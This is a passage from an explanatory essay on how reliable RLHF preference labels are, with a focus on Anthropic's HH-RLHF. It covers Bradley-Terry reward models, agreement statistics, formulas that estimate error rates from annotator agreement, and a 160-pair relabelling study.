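# How often experts would relabel RLHF preference data, and whether the errors are random or directional

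## What is a preference label, and when is it wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains chat models using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Researchers call that one the chosen response and the other the rejected response. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chat model to produce responses that score well. A wrong label can therefore teach the chat model something its developers did not intend. Several research groups have checked the labels by having other people judge the same pairs again.

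In one pair from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response suggested that the user talk with the dog and let it tell them what it needs. The other recommended a large dog bed, perhaps a throw pillow, and toys. The annotator marked the first as better. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) reprint this pair in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* as one where the better response is easy to pick out, and they hold that it is the rejected one. That seems right, but nobody knows why the annotator chose the other. The annotator could have clicked the wrong side of the screen or liked the joke, and the label would be the same in either case.

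### From a choice to a score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how they collected HH-RLHF. A crowdworker wrote a message to a model, saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there, so a typical dialogue yielded about four comparisons. For the "helpful" data, workers picked the more helpful and honest response. For the "harmless" data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the other response was labelled as chosen. Workers also indicated how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so training uses only which response in each pair was chosen, not how strongly it was preferred.

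A reward model turns these bits into scores. Most developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) credits to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. The probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so the score of an answer about dogs can't be compared with the score of an answer about tax.

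Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the labels people actually gave. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the penalty for one pair as

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\sigma(d)$ stands for $1/(1+e^{-d})$, the right-hand side of the formula above. Suppose a reward model already puts the bed and toys two points ahead of asking the dog. Had the annotator agreed, the penalty would be 0.13. Under the actual label it is 2.13. The pull on the score difference equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so it is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A wrong label on an easy pair pulls about seven times as hard as a right one.

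The formula allows for disagreement but treats all of it alike. If seven people in ten prefer A, the best-fitting lead is the logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 points, whether the other three have different tastes or misread the question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that most of the disagreements they examined came from individual preference, and they object to treating dissent as noise in this way.

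### What a disagreement can mean

Re-annotation means labelling existing pairs again, with other people or under a stricter procedure. The reference label is the label used to judge the original. A difference between the two can have at least four causes.

A label may be wrong because the annotator made a mistake they would correct on a second look. In another HH-RLHF pair, a user who was planning dates liked the idea of board games and asked whether there were "any others you'd recommend". It is unclear whether the user meant other games or other activities. The chosen response offered to invent a custom game and recommended nothing, while the rejected one suggested dancing, the beach, a hike and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues count this as mislabelling, based on the judgment of three new annotators. Researchers usually have to infer such mistakes from other people's judgments because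 they can no longer ask the original annotator.

A mistake about a checkable fact is harder to spot, because the annotator may stand by the label until someone shows them the evidence. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers wrote a test pair of responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance and suggests using Google. The other is fluent and detailed, but it gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The total is 538. An annotator who does not know that has good reason to prefer the second response.

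A third kind of error is a label that breaks the written instructions. For TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers a list of qualities in rough order of weight, with "essence" and "clarity" at the top and "concise" and "style" at the bottom. A labeller who prefers a stylish summary that misses the point of the post has made an error by that list, even if the preference is sincere. Labellers can make this kind of error only if they have instructions to break. Bai and colleagues largely let workers define "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so this kind of error hardly arises in PRISM.

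Annotators can also disagree because their tastes differ. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model gave 356 words of factors to consider and another gave 53 words. Zhang and colleagues list this pair under "verbosity", one of ten causes of disagreement they identified. Other causes involve layout, technical depth, literary style, or how readily a model should refuse. Vague prompts lead to disagreement too. Told to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another printed a command prompt, and both are reasonable interpretations. Annotators also have different standards. Two may see the same flaws in a pair of answers, but one marks a slight preference where the other would call both useless. Zhang and colleagues class only one of the ten causes as error.

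Whether a label is wrong depends on the instructions. Preferring the long necklace answer is a matter of taste if the task is to pick "the more helpful response", but it breaks the rules if the instructions ask for brevity. So the wrong labels in a dataset can't be counted until someone states the standard.

### When neither response deserves the label

A label can also be arbitrary when the annotator faces a forced choice, which is a task without an option such as "tie" or "both are bad". In some HH-RLHF pairs, for example, both responses give usable advice on cheating in an exam or killing birds. If they are equally bad, swapping chosen and rejected would not fix the label, and the only sensible correction is to remove the pair.

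Perhaps more often, one response is somewhat less bad than the other. The label is then correct as a comparison, which is all the Bradley-Terry formula requires. It becomes wrong when someone reads "chosen" as "good". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of HH-RLHF, calls this an "illusion of choice", in which annotators chose between harmful and less harmful responses while users of the dataset took the chosen ones to be harmless. HH-RLHF workers could partly avoid this forced choice, because comparisons given the weakest preference strength were left out of the data. But this worked only if they used the strength scale to signal indifference.

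A wrong label can be a random or a directional error. A random error is equally likely whatever features the better and worse responses have. A directional error is more likely when it favours a certain feature, such as length or a confident tone. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) draws a similar line between random and systematic variation among annotators, because a model can learn only the systematic part. Misclicks are presumably random, while trusting fluent prose over an honest "I don't know" is directional. An arbitrary pick between two bad answers could be either, depending on whether the annotator effectively chooses at random or, as Yeh and colleagues suspect some do, relies on inconsequential details.

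### Who counts as an expert

Papers tend to call whoever supplies the reference label an expert. In the earliest work, the researchers supply it themselves. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) compares hired labellers with its own authors, and Stiennon and colleagues define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Bai and colleagues also compare their crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), by contrast, the 58 "expert-level" labellers were mostly graduate students, which was the stated reason for considering them experts.

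A third group consists of annotators who passed some screening. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, has labels from ordinary crowdworkers and from people whom *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes as screened domain experts. Screening varies a great deal. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, about 200 annotators took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. The test showed that they understood the task, but not that they knew a subject such as chemistry. The annotators of its successor, HelpSteer2, lacked expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues filtered out prompts that contained code. None of the definitions above requires a licence, although outside this field "expert" would suggest a licensed professional, such as a physician who checks medical answers.

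Who can judge a label depends on what the disagreement is about. The researchers who wrote the instructions can decide whether a label follows them, but they have no special authority on a claim about tax law, which needs a specialist with time to look things up. Any attentive reader can catch a slip. Nobody has authority on taste, so if a graduate student prefers the short necklace answer and the crowdworker preferred the long one, that doesn't show the label is wrong. "Experts disagreed with the label" can refer to any of these four kinds of disagreement.

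### How to label the pairs again

Researchers can tell these cases apart with a sound re-annotation study. The study needs a random sample, since otherwise the result does not describe the dataset. Yeh and colleagues sorted pairs into four groups by how many of eight reward models agreed with the original label, then drew 40 pairs from each group. That suits a search for causes, but the groups differ in size, so a figure for the whole of HH-RLHF requires weighting each group by its size.

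The new annotators should not see the original label, because they might defer to it or look for faults in it. To avoid such anchoring, Kirk and colleagues hid from participants even the numbers behind their own earlier ratings. Yeh and colleagues named their options "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", which would reveal the original label to any annotator who saw those words. The order of the two responses should also be shuffled, because if some annotators favour the response on the left, keeping the original order would inflate agreement between the old and new labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* randomised the order in its final evaluations.

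A labeling form needs an option for ties, and the analysis needs a rule for handling them. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two unnamed models, the buttons are "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Yeh and colleagues offered "both are good" and "both are bad". Jha found that the share of MultiPref pairs on which experts and crowd workers name opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties and split votes are treated.

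One new annotator per pair is too few, because that person also makes mistakes. Yeh and colleagues used three, took the majority, and marked a pair "uncertain" when all three differed. A re-annotation study should also keep the dissenting labels. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added two more annotators when the first three were far apart, then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. That may be sensible for training data, but in a re-annotation study it would make the reference labels look more certain than they are.

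Finally, annotators should write down their reasons so that researchers can tell the four meanings of disagreement apart. Yeh and colleagues required an explanation for every label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a later NVIDIA dataset, had annotators write one or two sentences with each preference, then searched them for words such as "accurate" to see what had decided the choice. Researchers also have to decide whether annotators follow the original instructions or stricter ones, because under stricter instructions part of the disagreement comes from the change of rules.

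### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from six datasets. The workers for HH-RLHF came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the freelancing site Upwork.

| Dataset | Source | Who labelled | Labels per pair | Annotator identities published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, judging their own conversations | 1 | No |
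| TL;DR summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Usually 1 | Not in the paper, which has an anonymous survey of 21 labellers |
| Chatbot Arena | *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* | Visitors to the website, judging answers to their own prompts | 1 | No profiles; anyone may vote |
| MultiPref | Jha | Crowdworkers and screened experts | 4, two from each group | Separate labels, marked as crowd or expert |
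| HelpSteer2 | Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 US annotators, through Scale AI | 3 to 5 ratings of each response | Not in the first release |
| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 participants, rating answers to their own prompts from 1 to 100 | 1 person, who scores up to four responses | Pseudonymous IDs, linked to profiles |

HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so measuring disagreement requires somebody to label the pairs again. PRISM has detailed participant profiles, but no two participants rated the same conversation. HelpSteer2 used several raters but at first published only their combined scores. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations with help from the dataset's makers. Rater identities matter most for directional errors, since a bias may come from a few people. Bai and colleagues found at one stage that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of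 their data, so one worker's habit could affect a large share of HH-RLHF, and outsiders cannot trace it without rater identities.

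## What do agreement rates reveal about error rates?

Suppose a researcher and a crowdworker disagree on 37% of preference pairs. If every pair has a right answer, one of them is wrong each time they disagree. But the disagreement rate doesn't show which one, and it leaves out the pairs both got wrong. Estimating an error rate (the share of labels that are wrong by a stated standard) from a disagreement rate therefore requires assumptions about how people make mistakes. Under one simple set of assumptions, 37% disagreement means that each of them mislabels about 24.5% of pairs. If many of the pairs have no right answer, they could disagree on 37% without either making any mistakes.

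### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same pair. Raw agreement is simply that share. It can look better than it is, because two people who flip coins still agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two annotators chose the left and right responses at the same rates but without reading them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

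In an invented example, two annotators compare the same 100 pairs. Both choose left on 40 pairs and right on 33, so raw agreement is 73%. The first chooses left and the second right on 15 pairs, and they do the reverse on the remaining 12. The first annotator therefore chooses left 55 times and the second 52 times, so by chance both would choose left on 0.55 × 0.52 = 28.6% of pairs and right on 0.45 × 0.48 = 21.6%. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the sum of these, 50.2%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.46.

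If a study shuffles the order of the responses, annotators usually choose each side about half the time. Kappa is then close to 2 × raw agreement − 1, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.46, and 63% gives about 0.26.

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use remembered preferences, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, given how often each annotator accepted pairs. On another question in the same study, where the answers were more varied, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985.

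If a dataset stores its responses as "chosen" and "rejected", the original label is "chosen" for every pair. When a new annotator agrees with it on, say, 75% of pairs, chance agreement is also 75% and kappa is 0. To get a meaningful kappa, researchers have to code both labels another way, such as by which side of the screen showed the preferred response.

Fleiss' kappa can handle more than two annotators per response pair, and the annotators can differ from pair to pair. It starts from the share of two-annotator comparisons that agree. Three annotators allow three such comparisons, so a unanimous response pair scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. If 60 of 100 response pairs are unanimous and 40 are split, the average is 0.733. If chance agreement is 0.5, Fleiss' kappa is 0.47.

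Krippendorff's alpha is instead calculated from disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) defines it as one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels. Alpha can handle missing labels, and it can treat "much better" against "much worse" as a bigger disagreement than "much better" against "slightly better". All these coefficients measure consistency, so a group that shares a misconception can score a perfect 1.

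### The early figures

The founding RLHF papers all report agreement rates, but they don't all compare the same kinds of people. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers to judge summaries as the researchers did, and kept checking whether they did. On pairs of summaries from one early model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons where either person was indifferent. The standard errors are two and four points, respectively, so the difference could easily be chance. In the data used to train the reward model, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time.

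Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest, which paired a weaker model's summary with a human-written one. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. Discussion can correct slips and settle what the instructions mean, but people also defer to each other, so the 95% doesn't show that nearly every pair had a right answer.

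*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow a wide range of requests. The labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, who did not take the screening test or produce training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). Screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement, perhaps because OpenAI screened for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs.

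Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 pairs, which they call poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. They suspect the sample was unusually hard, since their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. A lower figure was also to be expected because Anthropic hadn't selected its workers for agreement or given them detailed definitions. The fairest comparison is with the 73% to 77% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' labellers and researchers, because Ouyang and colleagues' figures measure agreement among labellers.

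Later papers sometimes blur these differences. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues for agreement of only about 60% to 70% among crowdworkers, and treats this as a sign of noisy data. But the 63% figure is for agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, and most figures for summaries are above 70%.

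Careful recruiting does not guarantee higher agreement. *HREF* (2024), which tests how well models follow instructions, screened 50 candidates with ten easy pairs and kept 16. Four of them then labeled each pair. Comparing each annotator with the other three gave an average agreement of 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

### Ties and the wording of the task

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF. Two students judged each pair, and each student both rated the responses separately from 1 to 5 and chose between them or answered "None". The instructions asked about quality but deliberately did not define it.

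In the choice format, two students gave the same answer on only 59% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Most of the gap between this and the higher early figures comes from ties. Students answered "None" 20% of the time, and they picked opposite responses on just 19% of pairs. The published figures work out to about 50 pairs in every 100 where both students picked the same response, about 9 where both answered "None", and 22 where only one did. When both picked a response, they therefore agreed about 72% of the time (50 pairs out of 69), the same rate as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers, whose figures also leave out indifferent answers.

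*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), in which human judges compared AI-generated research ideas, has a more extreme case. Two people gave exactly the same answer 44.0% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90.0% of the time. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that the judges were very unreliable.

The same person can express different preferences when asked for ratings than when asked for a choice. Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's separate ratings into a preference and compared it with the choice that student made directly. The two matched on 60% of pairs and were opposite on 12%. In the rest, one of the formats produced a tie. Agreement between students was similar in both formats, so the study gives no evidence that choices produce cleaner data than ratings.

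### The same person, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test of consistency. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, with one answer drawing on the participant's personal history and the other not. Three days later, ten of them rejudged 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%).

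That figure doesn't depend on anyone else's taste, because participants judged answers to their own questions by their own standards. They repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) when they had first called one response "much better", but only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

The 68% probably overstates how often people reversed themselves, because a second answer of "about the same" doesn't count as preferring the same response. The task is also unusual, since few annotators judge answers about their own lives. Even so, the result makes 73% agreement between two strangers look less bad, because if people often fail to repeat their own choices, even annotators with identical tastes would sometimes disagree.

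### From agreement to error

*Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) presents a method for estimating workers' error rates without knowing the right answers. It starts from the observation that two workers choosing between two options agree when both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose that two annotators each mislabel a share $e$ of pairs. Suppose also that they err independently, and equally often whichever response is better. Both are right with probability $(1-e)^2$ and both are wrong with probability $e^2$, so their agreement $A$ is

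$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

At 63% agreement, each annotator's error rate is about 24.5%. In 1,000 pairs, two such annotators would both be right on about 570 and both wrong on about 60, which makes 630 agreements. Each would also be wrong on half of the 370 disagreements, or 185, which brings each annotator's total to 185 + 60 = 245 wrong labels. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because only one annotator is wrong in each disagreement, but it is more than half the disagreement rate because they sometimes make the same mistake.

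| Who compared with whom | Raw agreement | Error rate of each, under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with researchers | 77% | 13% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers with each other | 73% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: training labellers with each other | 72.6% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues: second group with each other | 77.3% | 13% |
| Bai and colleagues: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
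| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*: same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 20% |

The figures in the last column are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. For example, it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers made mistakes equally often by the researchers' own standard. In the last row, an "error" can only mean a choice that differs from the person's usual preference.

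The formula also implies that a reward model can predict labellers' choices more often than labellers agree with each other, though their agreement rate is often treated as a ceiling. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those labellers agreed with each other. A model that always chose the right answer would match a labeller with a 16% error rate on 84% of pairs, because only the labeller would make mistakes.

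### When the expert is wrong too

In a re-annotation study, the two sides usually have different error rates. If the reference label were never wrong, the disagreement rate $D$ would equal the crowdworkers' error rate. A fallible expert adds some disagreements by mislabelling pairs that the crowdworker got right, and hides others by repeating the crowdworker's mistake. If the two err independently, then

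$$e_{\text{crowd}} = \frac{D - e_{\text{expert}}}{1 - 2e_{\text{expert}}}$$

With 25% disagreement and an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, the crowdworkers' error rate is 0.15 / 0.8, or 18.75%. The answer depends heavily on the expert's error rate:

| Expert's error rate | Crowd error rate if they disagree on 25% of pairs | Crowd error rate if they disagree on 37% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 37% |
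| 5% | 22% | 36% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 15% | 14% | 31% |
| 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 25% | 0% | 24% |

The disagreement rate is consistent with the bottom row of the middle column, where the crowdworkers make no mistakes and the expert makes all of them.

The same arithmetic shows what would happen if an expert's labels replaced the crowd's. With 100 pairs, 25% disagreement and a 10% expert error rate, the expert would overturn 25 labels, of which about 17 were wrong and about 8 were right. About two more wrong labels would remain because the expert made the same mistake. The dataset would improve, from about 19 wrong labels to 10, but the 25% of labels overturned would overstate the crowd's error rate of about 19%. Overturn rates can mislead in the same way when experts check votes from chatbot arenas.

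### Adding a third annotator

The formula for a fallible expert needs the expert's error rate, which researchers rarely know, since experts also disagree among themselves. A third annotator removes the need to guess it. If annotators 1 and 2 have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the reasoning about two annotators gives

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2)$$

where $A_{12}$ is how often they agree. There is one such equation for every two annotators. Multiplying the two equations that involve annotator 1 and dividing by the remaining one cancels the other two error rates:

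$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12} - 1)(2A_{13} - 1)}{2A_{23} - 1}$$

Suppose annotator 1 is a crowdworker who agrees with each of two experts on 75% of pairs, while the experts agree with each other on 82%. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.64, or about 0.39. Its square root is 0.625, so $e_1$ is 18.75%. Applying the formula to either expert gives an error rate of 10%. These are the same numbers as before, but this calculation doesn't assume the expert's error rate.

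Joglekar and colleagues derived a slightly different form of this formula and a way to calculate margins of error for the result. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends it to larger groups by combining each worker with several pairs of other workers and pooling the estimates.

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, is more general. It gives each annotator a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can represent someone who favours the response on the left. The fitting procedure typically starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each annotator departs from them. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Joglekar and colleagues report that their simpler method was as accurate as this kind of procedure. Neither method works on HH-RLHF,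 which has only one anonymous label per comparison.

The three-annotator formula can give strange results on real figures. Suppose one of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agrees with each of two researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agree with each other 73% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated error rate of 10% for the labeller and 16% for each researcher, even though the researchers' judgment was the standard. The most likely explanation is that the 73% comes from a small sample. Its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 81%, and over that range the labeller's estimated error rate rises from about 1% to about 16%.

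### Pairs without a right answer

All of these formulas assume that one response in each pair is better, but some pairs are toss-ups. Two annotators agree on half of those by chance, and the formulas count their disagreements on the other half as evidence of mistakes.

If a share $t$ of the pairs are toss-ups, and annotators mislabel a share $e$ of the others, agreement becomes

$$A = \frac{t}{2} + (1 - t)\left[(1-e)^2 + e^2\right]$$

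With 73% agreement and no toss-ups, the error rate is 16%. If 30% of the pairs are toss-ups, the error rate on the remaining pairs falls to about 9.5%, and if 54% are toss-ups, it falls to zero. With 63% agreement, the error rate is zero if 74% of the pairs are toss-ups. Agreement between two people can't rule out that three quarters of HH-RLHF pairs are toss-ups, but it doesn't show that they are.

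A third label per pair doesn't help much either in distinguishing uniform errors from toss-ups. At 73% agreement, three annotators would be unanimous on 59.5% of pairs whether every pair had a 16% error rate or 54% of pairs were toss-ups. A fourth label does help, because four annotators would split two against two on about 11% of pairs if errors were uniform and about 20% if they came from toss-ups.

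Stiennon and colleagues report something close to this test, with a researcher as the fourth annotator. Where they had enough shared comparisons, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If toss-ups had caused all the disagreement, the majority would have matched the researchers no more often than a single labeller did. Independent errors at a rate of about 17% would have raised agreement to about 78%. Many of the disagreements about summaries therefore seem to have been individual mistakes, at least by the researchers' standard, that other labellers did not repeat. It is less clear whether the same is true of open-ended chat, since Anthropic's crowdworkers had looser instructions.

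Evidence from outside RLHF suggests that ambiguity can affect agreement a good deal. Nakamura and colleagues had three PhD students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same rules. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. Clarifying a vague rule raised agreement. The researchers conclude that the texts and rules were often ambiguous. The effect of clarifying the rule seems to support this, but texts that are merely difficult would also divide all three groups.

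Dsouza and Kovatchev reached nearly the opposite conclusion about HH-RLHF, that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of format. They counted a pair as ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The overlap between the pairs that met this test in one format and those that met it in the other was only 0.25. But two labels per pair are weak evidence for their conclusion. Two students choosing among five scores completely at random would be three or more points apart only 24% of the time. Roughly the same overlap could therefore occur even if a fixed set of pairs were so ambiguous that students scored them at random in both formats.

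### Mistakes that annotators share

Agreement rates make annotators look less accurate than they are when the two responses are about equally good, and more accurate when annotators share the same mistake. Shared mistakes have this effect because the formulas treat agreement on a wrong answer as a rare coincidence. For example, the fluent answer with the wrong number of US electors could fool many annotators. They would all agree, and every statistic in this section would count their label as reliable.

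Suppose all annotators choose the worse response on the same 10% of pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest. If overall agreement is 73%, the formula gives an error rate of 16%, but the true rate is about 27%. Hiring more annotators of the same kind would not reveal the difference. An expert who knows the relevant fact or looks it up could catch the shared errors, but an expert who is also swayed by fluent prose would confirm the wrong label.

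A milder form of the problem appears when some pairs are harder than others. If annotators mislabel 5% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each, their true error rate is 20%. They would agree on 72.5% of pairs, for which the formula would give an error rate of 16.5%. Joglekar and colleagues found in all three of their datasets, which covered matching photos of athletes, classifying images and grading students' work, that people made more mistakes on the same hard tasks, so their errors were not independent.

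Their estimates were fairly reliable despite this. For the two image datasets, the confidence intervals contained the workers' measured error rates at least as often as they should have, both at 95% and at lower confidence levels. For the grading data, the intervals were slightly off, but only at low confidence levels. One of the image datasets is weak evidence, though, because its "correct" answers were the majority's answers, so a mistake that most workers shared would have counted as correct there too.

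Agreement rates are especially likely to miss directional errors, because annotators may make the same ones. Random errors such as misclicks are independent across annotators, so they show up as disagreement. But if most annotators like long or confident answers, they will tend to agree even when that preference leads them to the wrong label. High inter-annotator agreement could therefore mean that the annotators were careful or that they all had the same bias.

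### How many pairs are enough?

Sampling error comes on top of all this. For a random sample of $n$ pairs, the 95% interval around an agreement rate $A$ is roughly

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With 40 relabelled pairs and a disagreement rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points either way. A 50% result would therefore be consistent with both a dataset where experts would change 40% of the labels and one where they would change 60%. The margin falls to about 8 points with 160 pairs and about 3 with 1,000. The simple formula for these margins is unreliable when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an expert overturned none of 40 labels, it would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which Joglekar and colleagues use for small samples, would allow a disagreement rate of up to about 9%.

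Sampling uncertainty in the agreement rate carries over into the estimated error rate. Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement on about 320 pairs has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the equal-error formula gives an error rate between 20% and 30%. With 60% agreement on only 40 pairs, the interval extends below 50%, where the formula has no solution.

These margins are also too narrow when a few people supply most of the labels. The 75 repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* have a margin of about 11 points if each one counts as a separate observation. But they came from ten people, and two or three unusually inconsistent participants could have lowered the agreement rate. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole annotators instead of single labels when they compute the margin, which again requires knowing who gave each label.

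## How much of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset would be labelled differently?

In the most direct test of HH-RLHF's labels, three members of a university lab relabelled 160 of its pairs and preferred the rejected response in 25% of them. Other figures for the same dataset range from 7% to more than 40%, but they measure different things: how often reward models contradict the label, how often the chosen response is harmful, or how often the chosen answer to a mathematics question is wrong. A chosen response can be harmful or wrong even if the annotator labelled the pair correctly.

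### Eight reward models vote

Yeh and colleagues began their 2024 study with eight reward models, which could score every pair in the dataset. They counted a model as agreeing with a label if it scored the chosen response above the rejected one. None of the eight agreed with the label on 7.11% of pairs, and between one and three agreed on another 18.66%. A majority of the models therefore disagreed with the annotator's label on 25.77% of the dataset.

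The 7.11% is far too high to be a coincidence. If all eight models guessed at random, they would unanimously contradict the label on one pair in 256, or 0.4%. Reward models do better than guessing, so the rate would be even lower if their errors were independent. The models may all have recognised a better response that the annotator missed, or they may share a bias. The vote alone isn't enough to tell which.

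The models also weren't independent of the labels. At least five of the eight had trained partly on HH-RLHF, and a model that has seen a wrong label in training is more likely to reproduce it. The committee could therefore have missed some wrong labels as well as disputing some right ones, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 25.77%. The committee's disagreements are still a good way to decide which pairs people should check first.

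### Three people relabel 160 pairs

In the 2024 study, people relabelled four groups of 40 pairs: one where no model agreed with the original label, one where one to three models did, and two where at least four did. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a relabelling of 160 pairs in more detail, and these may be the same pairs.

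The three annotators were from the researchers' lab and knew HH-RLHF well. They decided for themselves what "better" meant, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers had. They could pick one response or answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

By majority vote, the three annotators marked the rejected response as better in 25% of the pairs and both responses as bad in another 25%. In fewer than 5%, all three gave different answers. "Chosen is better" and "both are good" therefore make up at most half of the pairs, so the annotators confirmed the original choice in no more than half of the sample. When they preferred one response, they disagreed with the original label at least a third of the time. This rate is close to the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, and it is the fairer one to compare with that figure if those researchers mostly had to choose one response.

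The new labels are also uncertain. Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, which corresponds to raw agreement of only about 60%, because less agreement happens by chance with four options than with two. Some of the 40 or so original labels that were overturned were therefore probably right.

### Why the annotators objected

Yeh and colleagues then read the annotators' notes on pairs where the rejected response won, where both responses were bad, or where the annotators disagreed with each other. They sorted the problems into six sources of unreliability.

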